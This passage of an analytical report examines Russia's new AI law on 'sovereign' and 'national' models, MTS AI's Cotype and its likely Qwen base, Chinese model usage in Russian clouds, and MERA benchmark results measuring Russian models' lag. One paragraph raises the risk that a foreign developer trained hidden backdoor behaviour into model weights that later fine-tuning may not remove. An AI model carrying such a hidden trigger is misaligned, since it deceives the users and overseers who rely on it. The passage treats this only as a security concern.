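| T-Pro 2.0 (T-Bank) | Qwen, according to outside tests | National |
| BerryLM (Wildberries) | Qwen, according to outside tests | National |
| Cotype Nano (MTS AI) | Very likely Qwen | National |
| Cotype Pro 3 (MTS AI) | Probably a foreign open-weight model | National |
| Text encoder (MTS AI) | Random weights, according to MTS AI | Probably outside the law |

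GigaChat's synthetic training data could complicate its case. Sber would have to show that it can repeat the model's development with its own resources. That should be easy if it kept the data, but an examiner might object if a foreign model generated much of it.

It is still unclear how much a developer must change a foreign model before it counts as national. In August, when the government's first criteria became known, CNews reported that many AI companies would not qualify. The November drafts look more lenient. According to the news agency Prime's report *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), the developer must control the model's essential characteristics and be able to train it further without restriction, even if this changes what the model does. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model with a permissive licence can do that. The models must also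 be "trained in Russia", but since the same rules allow foreign models as a base, this presumably refers to the further training.

MTS AI's encoder is probably too small for the law to cover. Encoders typically have a few hundred million parameters, and even a larger one might not meet the definition's other requirement, a wide range of human-level tasks, because it is used to help search documents. The encoder is the only model MTS AI says it trained from scratch, but it is unlikely to earn the company sovereign status. A government customer could still use the encoder without that status, and would need an approved model only to write the answers.

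### Sales to government and critical industries

MTS AI's target customers include public bodies and banks, the customers most likely to lose their freedom to choose a model. Russian law counts banks as critical infrastructure, along with energy, transport and telecoms. In June, the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that sovereign and national models would be introduced first in significant critical infrastructure, according to *Григоренко: Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ* (2026) in the government newspaper Российская газета. On 26 November, SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) reported that the digital ministry wanted to make Russian AI compulsory in four fields.

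The law lets the government reserve a use for "sovereign and/or national" models, and much depends for MTS AI on which it chooses. If national models are allowed, the law could help MTS AI a great deal. A power company that can no longer use plain Qwen could buy a Cotype model built from Qwen, and MTS AI's further training would be worth paying for even if it only made the model legal to use. If the government insists on sovereign models, MTS AI could offer only other companies' models, for instance through its office agent Cowork.

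### Does the law protect the largest companies?

Natalya Kasperskaya, a co-founder of Kaspersky Lab who now runs the security company InfoWatch, argues that the law entrenches Sberbank and Yandex. The table supports her on sovereign models, because those two companies have the only plausible candidates in it. The proposed computing threshold would add to their advantage, since a newcomer would have to own or rent a thousand H100s, which cost $30 million to $40 million at world prices, just to obtain the lower status. But parliament also created a category that companies without their own model can use, and gave existing customers until 2032. Kasperskaya's argument would be much weaker if the final decrees opened most reserved uses to national models and dropped the threshold.

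Firm.One warns that the competition authority could find the same large companies dominant, because entering the market takes so much money, computing power, electricity and data. The risk is greater if they also receive state support and reserved customers. A dominant company may not refuse access to data without good reason, impose discriminatory terms or obstruct new entrants. The firm sells advice on such risks, and nobody has yet tested the argument on an AI developer. If it holds, it would help MTS AI more than threaten it, since a company of its size in this market is more likely to complain about a dominant rival than to be found dominant itself.

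Grigorenko defends the law by saying that the state wanted to "give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critically important fields. The official reason for reserving uses is safety in sensitive areas such as government information systems. A simpler rule on where data is processed would address part of that concern, because Qwen running on a Russian server with no outside connection sends nothing to China.

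The remaining worry is that a foreign developer could have trained hidden behaviour into the weights, which is hard to rule out. Further training may not remove such behaviour, so a national model built on Qwen could carry the same risk as Qwen. The security argument therefore supports sovereign models much better than national ones. The national category makes more sense as a way to help an industry that still needs Chinese models.

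Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin said members of the Artificial Intelligence Alliance have built their models from the start as a "sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers". That claim is hard to reconcile with T-Bank's T-Pro, one of the models the Alliance cites as proof of a mature Russian industry, because outside tests traced T-Pro 2.0 to Qwen. Vedyakhin also said he expected Chinese access rules to tighten without cutting Russia off completely, a milder threat than the word "sovereign" suggests.

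### What customers run

Russian companies' use of Chinese models is growing quickly despite the law's pressure to move away from them. On the platforms of MTS's cloud business, companies used 39.1 billion tokens from Chinese models in 2025 and more than 400 billion in the first half of 2026, or 11.3 times as many, according to CNews' *Потребление китайских LLM в России выросло более чем в 11 раз* (2026). Most of the platforms' users are large companies, which often run customer-service chatbots or generate marketing texts.

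The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), drawing on Kommersant, breaks this down into 261.1 billion tokens for Qwen, 91.2 billion for Z.ai's GLM and 81.4 billion for Moonshot AI's Kimi, or 433.7 billion in all. The 400 billion is evidently a rounded minimum, because 11.3 times 39.1 billion is about 442 billion. Based on that total, Qwen accounts for about 59% of the Chinese models' tokens, and all Chinese models outside the three families, including DeepSeek, account for the remaining 8 billion or so.

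On Yandex's platform, Yandex's own models produced 54% of the tokens in the same period, followed by Qwen with 21.2%, DeepSeek with 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS with 7.5% (Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026)). The 54% overstates the share from Russian-made weights, because Yandex built Alice AI LLM from Qwen. Qwen and models built from it could account for between a fifth and three quarters of the platform's tokens, depending on how customers divide their use among Yandex's models. Cloud.ru, which belonged to Sber's group until 2022, reported an 18-fold rise in total use in under eight months and said a significant part of the demand was for Chinese models.

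Customers prefer these models because they are cheap for their quality and, under sanctions, easier to pay for than Western services. They can also run on Russian servers, so companies can keep their data in Russia without buying a Russian model.

MTS does not appear to have published Cotype's share for comparison with those of the Chinese models, though Yandex gave a figure for its own models. Even a published share would miss much of Cotype's use, because a model on a customer's own server generates no tokens in MTS's cloud. There also seem to be no reliable estimates of each developer's share of market revenue. Token counts are a poor substitute, since a token from a large model can cost many times as much as one from a small model.

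The Russian market for cloud language models is small. MTS expects customers to spend almost 1.5 billion roubles, or about $18 million, on them in 2026. That is less than 1% of the 170 billion roubles that MTS AI's chief executive forecast for all Russian AI spending in 2025, and about half the price of the thousand H100s that a developer might need for a national model. A developer therefore could not justify buying the H100s through token sales alone.

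This helps explain why MTS sells access to models that compete with its own. Alibaba has already paid to train Qwen, and MTS can charge for every token without sharing the income with Alibaba, at least where the licence is free. MTS earns money from its servers whichever model the customer picks. A customer who starts with Qwen in the cloud may later want a private installation, and if Cotype is itself built on Qwen, the move should require few changes to the customer's software. But Yandex and Cloud.ru can download the same weights and undercut MTS on price. National status for Cotype would give MTS an advantage that competitors couldn't get by downloading a model.

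## How far Russian models lag

National status would let MTS AI sell Cotype in reserved sectors, but it doesn't show that Cotype is good. The main public evidence of how well Cotype performs comes from MERA, a set of Russian-language tests with a public ranking that the Artificial Intelligence Alliance runs.

### What MERA measures

MERA began with 21 tasks covering ten skills, according to *MERA* (2024), the paper that introduced it. In the later version used for the scores below, 15 tasks count towards the overall result. They include questions from Russia's school-leaving exam, quiz-show trivia, arithmetic, short Python programs and questions that require combining facts from several texts. Each task gives a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their plain average. (Cotype's 15 published task scores do average 0.633, its official total.)

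MERA gives every model fixed instructions and keeps the answers to these 15 tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. Another eight tasks have public answers and don't count. MERA publishes a result only if the developer submits it to the public table, so companies can keep poor results to themselves.

The scores in the table come from MERA's pages on individual models. The pages on foreign models include *Claude-Opus-4.6* (2026), *GPT-5.4* (2026), *GLM-5.1* (2026) and *GPT4o* (2024), and those on Russian models include *Cotype (preview)* (2024), *T-pro-it-1.0* (2024), *GigaChat 2 Pro* (2025) and *GigaChat Pro* (2024).

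| Model | Developer | Entered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 0.821 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | 0.804 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | Released July 2025 | 0.795 |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | Sber | March 2026 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 0.707 |
| GigaChat 2 Pro | Sber | March 2025 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | September 2024 | 0.642 |
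| Cotype (preview) | MTS AI | December 2024 | 0.633 |
| T-pro-it-1.0 | T-Bank | December 2024 | 0.629 |
| GigaChat Pro | Sber | November 2024 | 0.512 |

In mid-August 2026 the first four models stood 1st, 6th, 8th and 9th. At the end of May, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra was 22nd and Cotype (preview) was 43rd. Models drop in the ranking as newer ones arrive. GigaChat 2 Pro, for example, fell from 9th in May 2025 to 38th a year later with the same score. Yandex does not appear to have entered any model.

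### Cotype's place among the Russian models

MTS AI advertised Cotype Pro 2 as one of the top five Russian models on MERA. MERA seems to have no entry under that name, so the claim probably refers to Cotype (preview) or a close successor. The claim is plausible, since in December 2024 the preview scored slightly above T-Bank's model and far above GigaChat Pro. Sber overtook it the following spring with GigaChat 2 Pro and GigaChat 2 Max, which scored 0.67. The claim covers only Russian models, however, and GPT-4o had already scored higher three months before the preview appeared. The preview also came out 19 months before Cotype Pro 3, so its score doesn't show how good the current model is.

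Cotype's score on ruMMLU, a public test of knowledge in 57 subjects, looks suspicious. The model scored 0.903 on it but only 0.827 on MaMuRAMu, a secret test of the same subjects. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and GPT-4o did better on the secret test than on the public one, and Claude did equally well on both.

Claude scored 0.97 on the virology questions in the secret test but 0.578 in the public one, which suggests that the public answer key contains many errors, and the English original is known for wrong answers in this subject. Cotype scored 0.753 on the public questions, well above Claude, though knowledge of virology would hardly help a model match a faulty key. Its training data therefore very likely included the public questions and answers, or close copies. This may have been an accident, because copies circulate widely online, and it did not raise Cotype's overall score, which excludes ruMMLU.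 Still, the likely leak is a good reason to trust MERA's secret tasks more than any score on a public test.

### How much of the gap is reasoning

GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 0.15 lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on MERA, although the two were tested within two weeks of each other. Three of the 15 tasks account for two thirds of that gap: multi-step arithmetic, questions in mathematics and logic, and finding the longest sequence of letters that two strings share in the same order. On the last of these, Claude scored 0.964 and GigaChat 0.170. On the other 12 tasks, Claude averaged 0.831 and GigaChat 0.769.

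The test settings explain much of this gap. On MERA, Claude could write up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. GigaChat's entry lists no such allowance, and its instructions were to answer without showing any working. Comparing two long strings without written working is hard for people too. The gap still matters to customers who need calculations, but it reflects GigaChat's lack of reasoning in this test more than its knowledge or its Russian.

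The totals can also mislead in the other direction. GPT-5.2 ranks just below GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, but MERA's *GPT-5.2* (2025) records 0.984 for mathematics and logic and only 0.045 for a coding task. Such a low coding score is not credible for an OpenAI model. The model probably gave its answers in a form that the marking software rejected.

In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, questioned the large jump in coding scores between Sber's open model and its closed ones. Outsiders can now check Sber's coding results for themselves, because GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has open weights. On MERA Code, a separate set of programming tests, it scored 0.361 in March 2026, a small improvement on the 0.346 that the closed GigaChat 2 Max scored in July 2025. MERA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports a score of 0.472 for that model, which dates from around the same time as GigaChat 3.1 Ultra.

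### The companies behind the tests

Sber, MTS AI and T-Bank help build the tests on which they compete. *MERA Code* (2025), by Chervyakov, Kharitonov and colleagues, has 23 authors, of whom 11 work for Sber's AI division, three for MTS AI and three for T-Bank's technology company. Sber and T-Bank staff also worked on the tests for images, sound and video in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025). MTS AI, Sber and ITMO University created SWE-MERA, which tests models on tasks close to real software development.

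A company that writes a test knows which skills the test measures and can prepare its model for them, even if the model never sees the answers. But there is little sign of crude favouritism. MERA's staff entered the foreign models that lead the table and gave Claude the reasoning allowance that helped it reach first place.

MERA has replaced much of the old test because it had become too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human result on at least 11 tasks. MERA's *The AI Alliance has launched an open leaderboard* (2026) describes the first new ranking, MERA Reason, which opened in July 2026 with four sets of problems. One contains 310 Russian olympiad problems chosen by T-Bank. Another requires models to track characters moving between rooms over as many as 128 steps, where missing a single move can make the answer wrong.

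MERA (2026) followed in September with Text 2.0, which has 12 secret tests in four groups: understanding people, Russian culture, reasoning, and skills that agents need, such as choosing the right software tool. Within each group it uses a geometric mean, so a low score on one test lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. In its announcements of the two rankings, MERA doesn't mention how any Russian model performed.

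### Yandex, T-Bank and the international rankings

Yandex mostly publishes its own comparisons. In May 2026 it reported that Alice AI LLM Flash, a model for business customers, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of cases overall and 73% of dialogues, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). If there were no ties, GPT-5.4 mini won the other 44%, so the overall lead is modest. GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap model that scores several points below the full GPT-5.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The comparison may help a company choose an inexpensive model for documents, but it is weak evidence of how far Yandex lags the frontier.

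T-Bank's newer model, T-Pro 2.0, did much better than GigaChat on mathematics in 2025. *Advanced Reasoning on ruMATH-500*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists 94% for T-Pro 2.0 on a set of problems in Russian, 70.2% for GigaChat 2 Max and 68.2% for YandexGPT 5 Pro. Qwen3-32B, on which T-Pro 2.0 is probably based, scored 93.8%, so nearly all of this ability seems to have come from Alibaba's Qwen model. Likewise, how far a Cotype built on Qwen lagged behind the frontier would depend mainly on which Qwen model MTS AI started from, and only a little on MTS AI's own training.

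Russian models are hard to find in international comparisons. The first 90 rows of Epoch AI's index table in August 2026 contain only American and Chinese models, many of them small or more than a year old. The absence of Russian models does not show that they would rank low, because Epoch needs results on benchmarks that many models share, and Russian developers have little commercial reason to run English-language tests. But it means foreign evaluators provide almost no check on what Sber, Yandex and MTS AI report about their own models.

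### What the insiders say

Sberbank's German Gref said at Sber's GigaConf conference in September 2026 that Russian models were "by all estimates" about six months behind Chinese ones. He feared the gap would persist because success now depends on running many experiments in parallel, which takes computing power (Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026)).

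In October, Anton Frolov, who runs Sberbank's generative AI division, gave the same figure for the lag behind China and put the lag behind the best American models at "probably" about 12 months. In Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), he called the lag "not fatal" and blamed it on access to advanced chips. He also said that Russian models were at the level AI had reached at the start of the year, which would make the lag about nine months.

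Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, was more pessimistic. He expected unequal access to computing power to widen the gap, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026). He said this on 29 September, before the drone strikes put Yandex's supercomputers out of service.

All three have something to gain. Sber and Yandex would both benefit from state help in obtaining chips, so they have reason to stress the shortage. They also sell their models, so they have reason not to make the gap sound hopeless. The claim that Russian models are six months behind because of a lack of chips serves both interests. Frolov is also judging his own division's work. Krainov's forecast is the least helpful to sales and therefore somewhat more credible, but he did not put a number on it.

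MERA scores suggest that the six-month estimate was too optimistic, at least in the spring. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra entered the table in March 2026 and scored well below a Qwen model released eight months earlier. Part of the difference is because the Qwen model reasons before answering. Sber has since introduced GigaChat 3.5 Ultra.

Frolov's claim that Sber works "100 times" more cheaply also needs qualifying. By the rule of thumb used earlier, pre-training GigaChat 3 Ultra took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's estimates are about twice that for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, three times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 22 times for GPT-5 and 170 times for xAI's Grok 4, though the last two estimates are speculative. Only the largest American projects therefore come near a hundredfold difference, and their models are stronger.

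### Why the gaps don't add up

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Adding Gref's six months gives a lag of roughly nine months, not far from Frolov's 12.

The sum is flawed even if both figures are right. If Sber is six months behind China, its models in September matched China's models from March. The sum should therefore use the American lead over China in March, but Raschka's figure is from December.

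Epoch's index allows a rough correction. In its August table, the best Chinese model released before the end of March 2026 is Kimi K2.5, with 148.4 points. American developers first passed that score with GPT-5 in August 2025, seven to eight months before the end of March. Adding Gref's six months puts Sber 13 to 14 months behind the Americans in September, slightly more than Frolov's estimate.

This estimate is rough. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.5 runs from about 145 to 155 points, a range that American models crossed between April and December 2025. The total lag could therefore be from nine to 17 months, not counting any error in Gref's figure, which he gave without saying how he reached it.

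Other measures give different results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". A small difference in scores can still correspond to a lag of several months, particularly on a test where all the best models are close to full marks.

A month of lag also covers more progress than it used to. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A 12-month lag today therefore covers about as much improvement as a lag of nearly two years did at the old pace.

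That complicates any comparison with the past. Sber announced in November 2024 that GigaChat MAX had reached 80% on MMLU, the English original of ruMMLU. Dubow (2025) noted in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* that American models had done so more than a year before. OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed that mark in March 2023, 20 months earlier. The Russian lag in months has probably shrunk since Sber's announcement, but the gap in ability may not have shrunk at all.

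A lag measured in months also leaves out how much hardware it takes to run each model. For its MERA test, Sber ran GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on 32 Nvidia H100s, which have 16 times as much memory in total as the four A100s on which MTS AI ran Cotype (preview). MERA scores are not adjusted for that difference.

Small differences in quality between models have much larger effects when the models work as agents. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will finish the task in about 67% of attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish it in about 36%. Two models that score similarly on single questions can therefore perform very differently at the office work for which MTS AI sells Cowork.

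### Chips, institutions or use

The insiders attribute the lag to a shortage of chips. The economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, puts more weight on institutions. He accepts that war, sanctions and emigration have done damage, but argues that weak property rights, courts that lack independence and a lack of political competition had already made it hard to turn Russian inventions into successful businesses. He cites the historian Loren Graham, who told a Russian audience in 2016 that they wanted "the milk without the cow". Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector.

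His best examples are companies that Russians built abroad. Nebius, founded by Yandex's Arkady Volozh and based in the Netherlands, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. But leaving Russia freed Nebius from sanctions as well as from Russian institutions, so its success fits either explanation.

Russian companies could buy Nvidia's chips before the 2022 export controls but did not stock up on them. Yandex's YaLM-100B came out two years after OpenAI's larger GPT-3. Both facts support Kiselev's view that the weakness is older than the sanctions.

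China is the hardest case for both sides to explain. Like Russia, it concentrates power in few hands and lacks independent courts, yet its models are close to the frontier. American controls also restrict its access to chips, though it started with far more of them and can make some of its own. Most likely, Russia's institutions and small market held back investment before 2022, and sanctions then made it very hard to catch up.

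Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Russia's presidential administration, replied to Gref at the conference that larger and better models eventually run into limits, and that how people use a model and adapt it to real conditions matters far more. *Интеллект на службе* (2026), a column in Vedomosti, had argued two weeks earlier that Russia would gain more from adopting AI than from racing to build models. The argument is convenient for a government whose companies are behind. Epoch's index shows no sign of the limits Oreshkin described. His point about use is stronger, because a company gains little from an excellent model that it can't connect to its own documents.

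MTS AI's strategy of private installation, adaptation to particular industries and office agents fits this second point well. In MTS AI's own test of structured answers, Cotype Pro 2 solved 94% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 93%. This is weak evidence that Cotype Pro 2 is better, but it suggests that the company concentrated on what its customers needed.

The detailed MERA scores show a similar pattern. Cotype (preview) did worse than GPT-4o at programming and much worse at trivia, but it scored higher than GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.6 on questions that require combining facts from supplied texts. The task is close to what an assistant for searching company documents has to do.

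But if how a model is used matters more than the model itself, customers have less reason to pay for Cotype, since they could run Cowork on plain Qwen wherever the law allows. Model quality will matter more as customers hand over longer tasks. A bank that uses Cotype to sort complaints may never notice that the model is a year behind, but one that wants Cowork to prepare its monthly report unattended probably will.
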